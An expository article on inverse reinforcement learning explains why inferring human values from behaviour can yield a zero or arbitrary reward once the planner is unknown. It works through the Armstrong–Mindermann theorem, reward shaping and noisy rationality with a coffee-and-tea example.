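# Indifferent planners and the zero reward: how inferring human values from behaviour can return an empty answer

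## Inferring what a person wants from what the person does

Inferring a person's values from behaviour requires working out both what the person values and how they turn those values into action. Any behaviour can be explained perfectly by assuming that the person assigns zero value to everything and would act the same way whatever their values were. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out this empty answer, because hardly any explanation that fits the behaviour is simpler.

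Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave the problem its standard form in their 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The problem belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a score for how good each action is, and the program learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. A chess program can score 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but there is no obvious score for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore starts with people's behaviour and computes a reward that would account for it. Economists do something very similar, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they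 have converged on similar mathematics.

### Why not copy the behaviour

A program could imitate a person without inferring what the person wants. Imitation learning uses records of situations and actions to learn to reproduce the actions. But if the weight or friction of the objects on a robot's workbench changes, the human demonstrator's old movements may no longer accomplish the same task. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a copied rule of behaviour stays tied to its training conditions, while a reward can in principle carry over to conditions that nobody has demonstrated. This idea already appears in the 2000 paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning. As quoted in The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, they called the reward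 the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Rawat and Rust give an example from tax law. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past records are a poor guide to how Danes would buy cars if the tax were low. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners value from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do at other rates. They estimated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Judging whether people would be better off requires a reward, because a record of their purchases alone does not show how they would rank the outcomes.

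The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers estimated a reward for routes from 110 million trips, using 360 million adjustable parameters. The recommendations computed from this reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Besides handling new settings, the other reason to learn a reward is the hope of doing better than the person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that better prediction cannot achieve this, since even a perfectly accurate model of someone leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better, a machine also needs an account of the person's mistakes. Christiano calls this account "the main affair" because it determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. He grants that the inference works well enough in narrow domains,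 where people act roughly rationally and a crude model of error is about right. His example is driving from one point to another, which is also the domain of the Google result. He thinks the inference probably fails for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

### Policies, rewards and planners

A *situation* is what a person faces when choosing, and an *action* is one of the options available in it. A *policy*, π, is the rule that gives the person's action in every situation, including situations that never arise. A *reward function*, R, assigns each action in each situation a number representing how much the person values it.

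The *planner*, p, is a function that connects the two. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p(R) is how someone with the values R would behave. The planner captures all of the person's rationality and all of their mistakes. A perfectly rational planner returns, for any R, the policy that collects the most reward, while the planner of a forgetful or impatient person returns a worse policy. A planner returns a policy for every possible reward function, but a real person has only one set of values at a time, so an observer never sees more than one of the planner's outputs. A planner and a reward function are a *compatible pair* when together they produce the observed policy, p(R) = π.

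*Regret* is how much reward someone loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. In symbols it is

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R),

where V^π(R) is the total reward that the policy π can expect to collect and V\*(R) is the most that any policy could. The word is technical, and the person need not feel any. A *bias* is a mistake that recurs in the same direction, as opposed to a random slip. Neither notion applies to a policy on its own: without a reward function to measure against, no action is a mistake.

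The example used throughout is a person who chooses between coffee and tea three times a day, and always chooses coffee in the morning, tea at noon and coffee in the evening. Suppose the person values coffee in the morning, tea at noon and tea in the evening at 1 each, and the other drink each time at 0. Choosing coffee in the evening is then a mistake.

| | Morning | Noon | Evening | Whole day |
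|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink taken (the policy π) | coffee | tea | coffee | |
| Value of coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Value of tea | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Reward collected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Most reward available | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The planner in this account picks the more valued drink in the morning and at noon, and in the evening picks coffee out of habit, regardless of its value. With the values in the table, it returns coffee, tea, coffee, so the planner and the values form a compatible pair. They are also the *intended pair*, the compatible pair that people would accept as a fair account of this person's values and mistakes.

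A second account fits equally well. In this account, the person likes coffee in the evening and makes no mistakes, so the planner is perfectly rational, evening coffee has the value 1, and the regret is zero. A helper who believes the first account would bring tea in the evening, while one who believes the second would bring coffee. Watching the person for a third week would not help the helper choose between the accounts, because both predict the same three drinks every day.

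In practice, researchers get past this point by choosing the planner themselves. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the chosen link between reward and policy the "model of behavior" and treats knowledge of it as a precondition of the inference. The usual choice is some form of rationality. Both fields that Rawat and Rust survey assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, with random shocks added so that the choices look probabilistic from outside. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation when the person is still learning how to act well. They instead model a learner whose choices improve over time, and prove that an observer can recover the reward with guarantees in some such settings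 and that no guarantee is possible in others. This planner is more realistic, but the researchers still chose it before looking at any behaviour. The empty answer can arise when researchers don't choose a planner and have to infer both the planner and the reward from the data.

### Where the problem comes from

Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, posed the problem in October 2017 in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. It opens with a toy agent in a world of three buttons. The agent presses the first button over and over. If an outsider presses the third, the agent switches to the second button, and if the outsider presses again, it switches back. Armstrong asks what this agent wants, and offers three readings:

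- It wants to press the first button, and the outsider's intervention overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery.
- It wants to press the second, and the intervention frees it from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation.
- It always wants to press whichever button it is pressing, and the intervention changes its tastes.

The reader knows the agent's complete program, and the program does not favour any of the three.

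The post then turns to people. It defines a planner and a compatible pair, and lists several pairs that fit any given human policy. One of them combines a constant reward with a planner that turns every reward into the observed policy. Armstrong writes that he initially expected description length (the length of the shortest program that produces an object) to separate the sensible pair from the others, then gives a short proof that it does not. More posts followed over the next weeks on bias, regret and extra assumptions that might help, and the paper with Mindermann came after them.

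Some early readers rejected the set-up. One asked, in the comments on the cross-posted copy of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, why the right answer about the button-presser was not simply "none". A retractable pen also behaves differently depending on whether somebody has pressed a button, and nobody asks what it prefers. The reader thought that a reward function suits an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the best, as a chess program does, and is at most a convenient description of anything else. Armstrong replied that many human values, the ones people have not examined much, behave like the agent with the buttons, because considerations sway them and nobody is sure whether those considerations have anything to do with value. The objection looks right about pens, but if reward functions do not apply to people either, there is no reason to infer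 one for them by any method.

### Granting the observer the whole policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, including those in which somebody manipulates or coerces the person. No data set could contain this, and real observers see only a small part of a person's behaviour. One reader of the 2017 post guessed that the argument would depend on whether anyone can fully observe a policy. Armstrong answered that knowing the policy makes the problem "easier, not harder", which implies that more realistic assumptions would not remove the difficulty.

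If the complete policy cannot single out the intended pair, part of the policy cannot either, because removing observations can only lengthen the list of candidates. In the drinks example, suppose the observer has seen the person only in the morning and at noon. Every pair that produces the full policy also fits this shorter record, and so do many others, including pairs that predict tea in the evening. Watching the person in more environments would not help, since the complete policy already covers all of them.

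Scientists ordinarily choose between rival explanations by checking which one predicts better. Under this assumption, that test cannot separate the compatible pairs, because each one predicts every action correctly and no further action is left to predict. Identifying the intended pair therefore requires a criterion other than predictive success.

In his "easy goal inference problem", Christiano also gives the observer a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and adds unlimited computing power. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He considers the problem wide open, and very hard even for a simple creature in a toy universe. He thinks enough progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but is much more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

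In 2018 Rohin Shah, the editor of a series of posts on value learning, placed Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* directly after Christiano's essay. Shah's introduction asks whether a machine, if it needs to understand people's systematic mistakes before it can do better than they do, could learn the mistakes and the reward together from the same data. He summarises the answer in Armstrong's post and the paper as "Not without more assumptions." One commenter read the post as rejecting inverse reinforcement learning entirely. Armstrong replied that he wanted to make it work and that the impossibility result was the obstacle he now had to get around.

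## The zero reward when the person is assumed to be rational

The zero reward appeared in inverse reinforcement learning well before anyone tried to infer the planner. Researchers originally assumed that the person was perfectly rational, so only the reward function was unknown. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that a reward of zero everywhere could explain such a person's behaviour. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call the key issue "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

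### A condition that zero always meets

Ng and Russell found an exact test for whether a reward function makes a policy optimal. Their rewards attach to situations, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action a,

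(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each situation, and I is the identity matrix. P_π is a table of the chances of moving from each situation to each other one when the person follows the policy, and P_a is the same table for taking action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R adds up the reward now, the discounted reward one step later, and so on, which gives the total the person can expect from each situation onwards by following π. Multiplying by P_π averages these totals over the situations the policy leads to next, and multiplying by P_a does the same for action a. The condition therefore requires that the person can never expect a higher total by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it.

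With R = 0, every total is zero, so both averages are zero and the condition holds because 0 ≥ 0. With a constant reward c, every total is c/(1 − γ), so the difference is again zero. In both cases the person's choices don't change the total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

In the drinks example, values attach to the drinks and no drink affects what happens later, so the test requires only three comparisons. Coffee must be worth at least as much as tea in the morning and in the evening, and tea at least as much as coffee at noon. The zero reward meets all three conditions, but the intended values fail the evening one because they put tea at 1 and coffee at 0. Assuming perfect rationality therefore rules out the intended values but not the zero reward.

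If the person is assumed to be rational, a zero reward fits the observed policy only because it makes all policies tie for best. A rational planner given this reward could return any of them, whereas a planner that ignores the reward would always return the observed one. Most remedies for this older problem break the ties or penalise them.

### More experiments do not help

Amin and Singh asked whether better evidence could exclude the zero reward. They let the observer choose one environment after another and see the person's whole policy in each. Each experiment adds inequalities like the one above, and only rewards that satisfy all of them remain candidates. The zero reward satisfies every such inequality, so no sequence of experiments can exclude it.

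A second argument in the same paper shows that a better algorithm could not avoid this problem. Suppose an algorithm always recognised people whose reward is zero. Such people may do anything, so one of them may behave exactly like someone who strongly prefers coffee. The algorithm would then have to return zero for the coffee lover too. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the reward only when it is not constant, and accept any output otherwise.

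They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity covers the constant reward and simple arithmetic changes, such as adding the same number to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) give the same incentives in different units. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards give different incentives but both make the observed policy optimal in the environments tried so far.

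Further experiments can remove the experimental kind. Amin and Singh prove that a small (logarithmic) number is enough if the observer can freely set the chances of moving between situations. For example, suppose someone's favourite drink has the value 1 and their least favourite has the value 0, and they choose between a third drink and a lottery over those two. Each choice shows whether the third drink is worth more or less than the lottery, so well-chosen lotteries halve the uncertainty each time, and ten choices fix the value to within about a thousandth. But these choices don't rule out indifference, because someone who valued all three drinks equally could have made the same ones.

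Grouping the zero reward with changes of units makes it look more harmless than it is. By Amin and Singh's own definition, two rewards are equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment. The zero reward makes every policy optimal, but a liking for coffee does not, so the two are not equivalent, whatever units the liking is measured in.

The same problem arises in the theory of consumer choice. A utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward, explains a shopper's purchases if the shopper could never have afforded a basket with higher utility than the one they bought. A constant utility function gives every basket the same utility, so it explains any purchases. Economists exclude it by assuming *non-satiation*, which means that close to any basket there is another the shopper would prefer.

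With this assumption, some purchases no longer fit any utility function. Suppose a shopper buys basket A on Monday although B costs less, and buys B on Tuesday although A costs less. On Monday the shopper could have bought B and had money left for something slightly better, so A must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies that B has the higher utility. Only a shopper who makes mistakes, or whose tastes change, could do both. The assumption is about the shopper, and it could not have been inferred from any record of purchases.

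### Choosing the reward with the widest margin

Ng and Russell's own remedy keeps their condition and adds a rule for choosing among the rewards that meet it. According to The Gradient, the rule is to choose the reward that gives the observed action the largest possible margin over the next-best action. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a cap on the size of the rewards, which is needed because doubling a reward doubles every margin. They also list an optional penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, to favour answers in which few situations carry any reward. The result is a *linear programme*, the problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, which computers solve efficiently.

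Suppose each drink must have a value between 0 and 1. The zero reward has a margin of 0 at every time of day. Giving 1 to each drink the person takes and 0 to each drink they refuse produces a margin of 1 three times a day, for a total of 3, the highest possible. The penalty lowers this score to 3 − 3λ. If the preference for simple rewards is strong enough that λ is greater than 1, the score is negative, and the zero reward, which still scores 0, scores highest again.

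Even with a mild penalty, the winning answer is just the *policy-following reward*, R_π, which gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. It only restates the behaviour as values, and it implies that the person wants coffee in the evening. This is usually less of a problem in larger settings, because researchers restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's average speed. A reward of that form cannot give every action its own independent value.

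Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, measure the margin against a whole policy. They first estimate the set of rewards under which the observed policy is optimal or nearly so. They note that this set is never empty because it always contains the zero reward. They then pick the reward in the set that gives the largest gap between what the observed policy and a known worse policy collect. For the worse policy, they suggest choosing actions at random, which is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions have the same expected reward.

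Under the policy-following reward, the person in the drinks example collects 3 a day and a random drinker collects 1.5 on average, a gap of 1.5. Under the zero reward, the gap is 0. The method assigns a reward of zero to actions that never occur in the records, so here too it produces the policy-following reward.

Kim and colleagues use a second source of evidence, in which people say which of two recorded courses of behaviour, A or B, they prefer. These comparisons can also lead to the zero reward. If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, only rewards that score A and B equally contradict neither rater, so minimising the error over conflicting ratings can produce a reward of zero. Kim and colleagues therefore tolerate some error. Where the ratings justify it, they also require A's total reward to exceed B's by at least a fixed amount δ, which rules out the zero reward.

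The tests used simulated problems with ten situations and two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.9 in every situation, and ran 200 trials for each amount of data. The linear programme generally came closer to the truly optimal behaviour than a maximum-likelihood method did. Adding comparisons reduced the error further, especially when the ratings also showed how strong each preference was.

Comparisons could in principle reveal the evening mistake in the drinks example. The person might say that tea would have been better by at least δ. But if the researcher assumes the person is rational, the choice of coffee implies that it was at least as good as tea. Both constraints can hold only if the researcher tolerates a policy that falls short of the best by δ or more.

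### Noisy rationality

The remedy most common today changes the planner. *Noisy rationality* is the assumption that people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all available actions. Kang (2026) derives the rule in two ways in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. In the economists' version, each action's value includes a random shock that only the person sees, and the person picks the action with the highest total. In the machine-learning version, the person receives a bonus for *entropy*, which here means unpredictability, and so deliberately randomises their actions. Kang proves that the two versions predict the same choices, so no record of behaviour could distinguish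 them.

The economists' version and the machine-learning version differ, however, on what an unusual choice means. If someone who nearly always drinks coffee has tea one morning, the economists' version implies that tea was the better drink that day for a reason the observer could not see. In the machine-learning version, the tea was part of a deliberate mixture. The same formula can also describe a person who sometimes makes mistakes, so it does not by itself settle whether the tea was one.

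Assuming noisy rationality removes the ties between optimal policies. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, every reward function has exactly one optimal policy when the entropy bonus has a weight β above zero. For the zero reward, with the usual way of measuring entropy, that policy chooses all actions equally often. Data can therefore contradict the zero reward by showing that the person chooses some actions more often than others.

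Suppose the person drinks coffee on nine of ten mornings and tea on the other. The *likelihood* of a reward is the probability it gives to this exact sequence of drinks. A constant reward makes coffee and tea equally likely each morning, so its likelihood is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. If the reward for coffee is higher than the reward for tea by ln 9, about 2.2, the formula gives coffee a probability of 0.9. The likelihood is then 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387, which is about forty times as high as for the constant reward.

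| Value of coffee minus value of tea | Predicted probability of coffee | Likelihood of the ten mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant reward) | 0.50 | 0.00098 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.0160 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.0387 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.0153 |

A gap of ln 9 fits best because it predicts coffee exactly as often as the person drank it. Someone who chose at random would get a gap of about zero, which would be a fair answer. For the person in the original example, who drinks coffee every morning, a gap of 5 fits well but a larger gap always fits better, so no finite value is best and researchers have to set a limit.

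The size of the gap also depends on the assumed noise, β. The table uses β = 1. With β = 2, the same choices require a gap of 2 ln 9, so behaviour determines only the ratio of the gap to the noise.

Under noisy rationality, too, a reward can merely repeat the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting a policy directly to the data is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning in which each action's reward is β times the logarithm of its probability. For the ten mornings, that gives coffee a reward of ln 0.9, about −0.11, and tea a reward of ln 0.1, about −2.30, with the required difference of ln 9. Fitting the data therefore excludes the zero reward but does not show that the person has any values beyond a tendency to choose coffee.

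### What behaviour still leaves open

Under noisy rationality, with the noise and the discount factor fixed, Kang can say exactly which changes of reward leave the policy as it was. Assign each situation s any number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next situation. This operation is called *reward shaping*. Over time the added terms cancel: the amount subtracted at one step comes back at the next, and only the potential of the starting situation is left. The person cannot influence where they start, so no action becomes more or less attractive than another. Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar the proof that in this setting no other change preserves the policy.

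Cevher's lecture slides in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* give the same kind of shaping for a perfectly rational agent, whose reward can also be rescaled. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case of this shaping in which all situations have the same potential.

The ambiguity matters because one reason for inferring a reward was to predict behaviour in new conditions, and the inferred reward may fail to do this. Suppose morning coffee leaves the person alert an hour later and tea leaves them drowsy, and let γ be 0.9. On one account, the coffee itself is worth 0.9 and being alert is worth nothing. On another, the coffee is worth nothing and being alert is worth 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9 in the morning. Giving the alert situation a potential of 1, and all others 0, turns the first account into the second. Both accounts predict the same choices between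 coffee and tea, but they differ about a decaffeinated coffee that tastes identical. The person would enjoy it as much as ever on the first account and have no use for it on the second.

Economists commonly deal with this through an *anchor action*. In every situation, they treat the reward of one action as known and set it to zero. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. The logarithms of the choice probabilities then give the difference in value between each action and the anchor, and the anchor's known reward fixes the value of each situation. Subtracting the value of what comes later from the value of each action leaves its immediate reward.

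Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which choices the model can represent, but it does affect predictions about new conditions. The second coffee account gives a reward of 1 to everything the person does while alert, so requiring some action in the alert situation to have a reward of zero rules that account out. This leaves the first account, and if the second is true, the forecast about decaffeinated coffee will be wrong. A real cost, such as the price of an engine, is a better basis for an anchor than a zero chosen for convenience.

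A machine-learning method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn from data how to separate immediate reward from later value. Kang finds that it resolves the ambiguity only when four conditions all hold. Two of them are that the reward depends only on the situation and that each action's outcome is certain.

Comparing an inferred reward's numbers with the true ones is therefore not enough to check it. Arora and Doshi recommend computing a policy from the inferred reward and measuring that policy's regret under the true reward. The zero reward has no definite score on this test, because every policy is optimal for it. With the intended values in the drinks example, a policy chosen under the zero reward could collect anything from 0 to 3 a day. The test also requires knowing the true reward, so it works in simulations but not on people.

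### The planner behind each remedy

The entropy bonus also depends on a choice of reference distribution over the actions, against which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure entropy. The usual reference gives all actions equal weight. Suppose the reference instead gives coffee nine times the weight of tea. The zero reward then predicts coffee on 90 per cent of mornings, and its likelihood is 0.0387, the same as that of the ln 9 gap under the usual reference. The person may value coffee more, or may value both drinks equally while the planner contains a habit of drinking coffee, and the ten mornings do not favour either explanation.

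Noisy rationality excludes the zero reward only because researchers assume that the planner has no habit that produces choices regardless of values. The margin methods also depend on an assumption about the planner, that it picks the best action, because a wide margin doesn't show what someone values if their choices don't follow their values. Comparisons by raters help only if we assume that the raters' answers reflect what they value. In each case, researchers get a nonzero reward by deciding how values turn into behaviour before they look at the data.

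## How a planner that ignores the reward fits any behaviour

Suppose researchers stop assuming anything about how values turn into behaviour and try to infer the planner along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the person's behaviour then puts no limit at all on what the person might value. Theorem 1 of their 2018 paper has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
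- For every planner p, and every policy π that p returns for at least one reward, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Then p returns π for R, as the theorem requires. The second part only states what it means for a planner to return a policy.

The planner in the proof is the *indifferent planner*, p_π. In the drinks example, it returns the same choices (coffee, tea, coffee) whether the person loves tea, hates tea, or doesn't care about either drink.

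The paper states the theorem for policies that pick one action in each situation. If the situation includes everything that has happened so far, the theorem also covers people whose choices depend on the past. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem for policies that give each action a probability, and for planners that take a model of the world as well as a reward. The proof is nearly the same. It uses a planner that returns the observed policy in the world where the person was observed, whatever the reward.

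### Any reward will do

The indifferent planner already contains the whole policy, so any reward paired with it fits the behaviour. The reward could be zero everywhere, it could assign evening tea a value of 1 or −1, or it could match the person's actual values. An observer who paired the actual values with the indifferent planner would be right about what the person wants, but only by luck, because the opposite values fit the same behaviour equally well.

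Zero is special among these rewards only because it is the simplest to describe. One reader of *Humans have no values*, an early version of Armstrong's 2017 post, suggested that if the list of compatible pairs was finite, the observer would at least have learned something about the person's values. Someone replied in the thread that every reward function is on the list, because the indifferent planner is compatible with all of them, though some of the resulting pairs are complicated.

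Offering someone a bribe cannot rule out the indifferent planner, even if their choices respond to the money. Suppose a person switches from coffee to tea when somebody offers them £5. The offer creates a new situation, and the policy already includes what the person does in it. The indifferent planner for this person returns tea on mornings with an offer and coffee on mornings without one, whatever the person values. It can therefore reproduce the behaviour of someone who responds sensibly to every incentive. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to change the person's values while keeping the situation the same, but whatever the experimenter did to change them would be part of the situation.

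This differs from the ties that let the zero reward fit a rational person, because a small change in the reward can break a tie. If morning tea becomes worth slightly more than morning coffee, a rational planner has to return tea, but the indifferent planner still returns coffee.

Amin and Singh describe two kinds of ambiguity that arise even when people choose optimally, one about the units of the reward and one about which experiments the observer has run. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third, which comes from not knowing how irrational the person is. They consider it worse because watching the person in more tasks does not necessarily remove it. The remedies for ambiguity about a rational person's reward, such as wide margins and noisy choice, assume a particular planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption.

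### Other pairs built from the policy

The reward can also encode the observed policy. The *greedy planner*, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so it returns the observed policy when paired with the policy-following reward R_π. A planner that looked far ahead would return the same policy, because following it already earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

Negating both the planner and the reward produces another pair that fits the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p negates the reward before using it. The negative of the greedy planner therefore picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Given −R_π, which assigns −1 to the person's action and 0 to the alternatives, it again returns the observed policy.

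The same operation works on any compatible pair, including the intended one. If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Negating the intended pair gives a description of someone who wants the opposite of what the person wants and is systematically bad at getting it.

In the drinks example, the five pairs look like this. Each cell for a time of day gives the value of coffee, then the value of tea.

| Pair | What the planner does | Morning | Noon | Evening | Daily regret |
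|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward (p_π, 0) | Returns coffee, tea, coffee for any reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner, policy-following reward (p_g, R_π) | Picks the more valued drink | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Both negated (−p_g, −R_π) | Picks the less valued drink | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | 3 |
| Intended pair | Picks the more valued drink, except for coffee out of habit in the evening | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
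| Negated intended pair | Picks the less valued drink, except for coffee out of habit in the evening | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 2 |

All five pairs predict the same three drinks, but they differ in how many of those drinks are mistakes. Evening coffee is the only mistake under the intended pair and the only correct choice under its negation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe pairs that use the indifferent planner and the zero reward in some situations, and the greedy planner and the policy-following reward in the others. Suppose such a pair is indifferent only in the evening. Its planner picks the more valued drink in the morning and at noon, and takes coffee in the evening regardless of the values, so it is the same planner as in the intended pair. The two pairs differ only in their evening values, with both drinks worth 0 in this pair and tea worth 1 in the intended one. So even an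 observer who knew the intended planner could not learn from the person's behaviour that they would rather have tea in the evening.

It is hard to reject the indifferent planner on the grounds that no mind works that way, because a person acting out of habit is partly ignoring the reward. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model coercion with a planner that is fully rational in ordinary circumstances but, once somebody has drugged or brainwashed the person, returns the imposed behaviour whatever the person values. A rule that planners must never ignore the reward would exclude these accounts of habit and coercion along with the indifferent planner.

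A reader of the 2018 repost of Armstrong's article thought that one example ruled out the strange pairs. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich. The negated rewards imply that he wanted to stab himself, and the constant reward implies that he didn't care. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but a vast number of others remain. The example also depends on the reader knowing what he wanted. An observer who only saw him make the sandwich could explain it with any of the pairs.

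Observing a person in more tasks does not rule out the negated pair either, even if the person uses the same planner in all of them. Shah and colleagues give the example of a perfectly rational person with the reward r\*, who behaves in every task exactly like someone trying to collect as little of −r\* as possible.

### Counting the planners

The strange pairs might still be harmless if observing behaviour made them less likely than sensible ones. We can check this in the drinks example by counting. If each drink at each time of day has a value of 0 or 1, there are six values to set, which gives 2⁶ = 64 reward functions. Three choices between two drinks give 2³ = 8 policies. A planner assigns one of the 8 policies to each of the 64 reward functions, so there are 8⁶⁴ planners, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

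A planner fits the observed behaviour under a given reward if it returns coffee, tea, coffee for that reward. It can return anything for the other 63 rewards, so 8⁶³ planners fit, exactly one in eight. This count is the same for every reward, including the intended reward, the zero reward and the policy-following reward.

To turn the count into a statement about belief, Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of the policy given the reward as a sum over planners:

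P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

P(p) is the *prior* probability of a planner, or how likely the observer thinks it is before seeing any behaviour. In this example, P(π | R, p) is 1 if the planner returns the policy for that reward and 0 if it doesn't. If all planners are equally likely whatever the reward, the sum is 1/8 for every reward. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the balance between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. An observer who began 70 per cent sure that the person preferred tea in the evening is therefore still 70 per cent sure after seeing the entire policy.

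The observer learns hardly more about the planner. Seeing the policy excludes only the planners that do not return it for any reward, which make up (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.02 per cent, of the total. The reply in the *Humans have no values* thread makes the general point that almost all planners return each policy for at least one reward. In the drinks example, at least 99.8 per cent of them do.

The observer would learn nothing about the reward even if indifferent planners were banned. Eight planners ignore the reward completely, one for each policy. Without them, 8⁶⁴ − 8 planners remain, and 8⁶³ − 1 of these fit the behaviour under any given reward, which is still exactly one in eight. The indifferent planner does make the proof of Theorem 1 short.

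Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a more general version of this count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function has finite sets of possible inputs and outputs, and we have seen its outputs for some of the inputs. Among all the functions that fit what we have seen, equal numbers give each possible output for any unseen input. For example, suppose a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 15 quintillion of the functions that match these observations turn 0 into 0, and the same number turn it into each of the other eighteen numbers, even though most people would guess 0.

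Theorems of this kind are called *No Free Lunch* theorems. A planner takes a reward as input and returns a policy. If an observer gives equal weight to all planners, finding out what the person would do under 63 of the 64 rewards provides no information about what they would do under the last one. Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with other problems does not help either, if the observer gives equal weight to every way those problems might be related. By their argument, this observer could know the planners of a million other people completely and learn nothing from them about the next person's.

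To learn anything, the observer has to treat some planners as more likely than others beforehand. Suppose they give half the probability to the greedy planner, with ties going to coffee, and spread the other half evenly over all planners. Nine of the 64 rewards make the greedy planner return coffee, tea, coffee. If all rewards were equally likely at the start, seeing the person make those choices raises the probability that they have one of these nine from 14 per cent to about 60 per cent.

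This happens only because the observer thought the person was probably greedy, and here that belief leads the observer away from the intended values. Those values imply that the person made a mistake in the evening, so they are not among the nine, and their probability falls from 1.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In their version, what is corresponds to the person's behaviour, and the further assumption is about the planner.

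### Choices that vary from day to day

People do not always choose the same drink, and a planner can ignore the reward in that case too. Suppose that the person's choice between coffee and tea follows the formula

log-odds of coffee = β × (value of coffee − value of tea) + default.

The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of coffee to the probability of tea. The multiplier β, which is zero or more, measures how strongly the choice responds to the person's values. It is the inverse of the noise that the previous section called β, so a larger β here means less noise. The default is a tendency to pick coffee regardless of its value, such as a habit.

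Someone who drinks coffee on nine mornings out of ten has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2. Many combinations produce this number:

| β | Value of coffee minus value of tea | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | any number | 2.2 | 2.2 |

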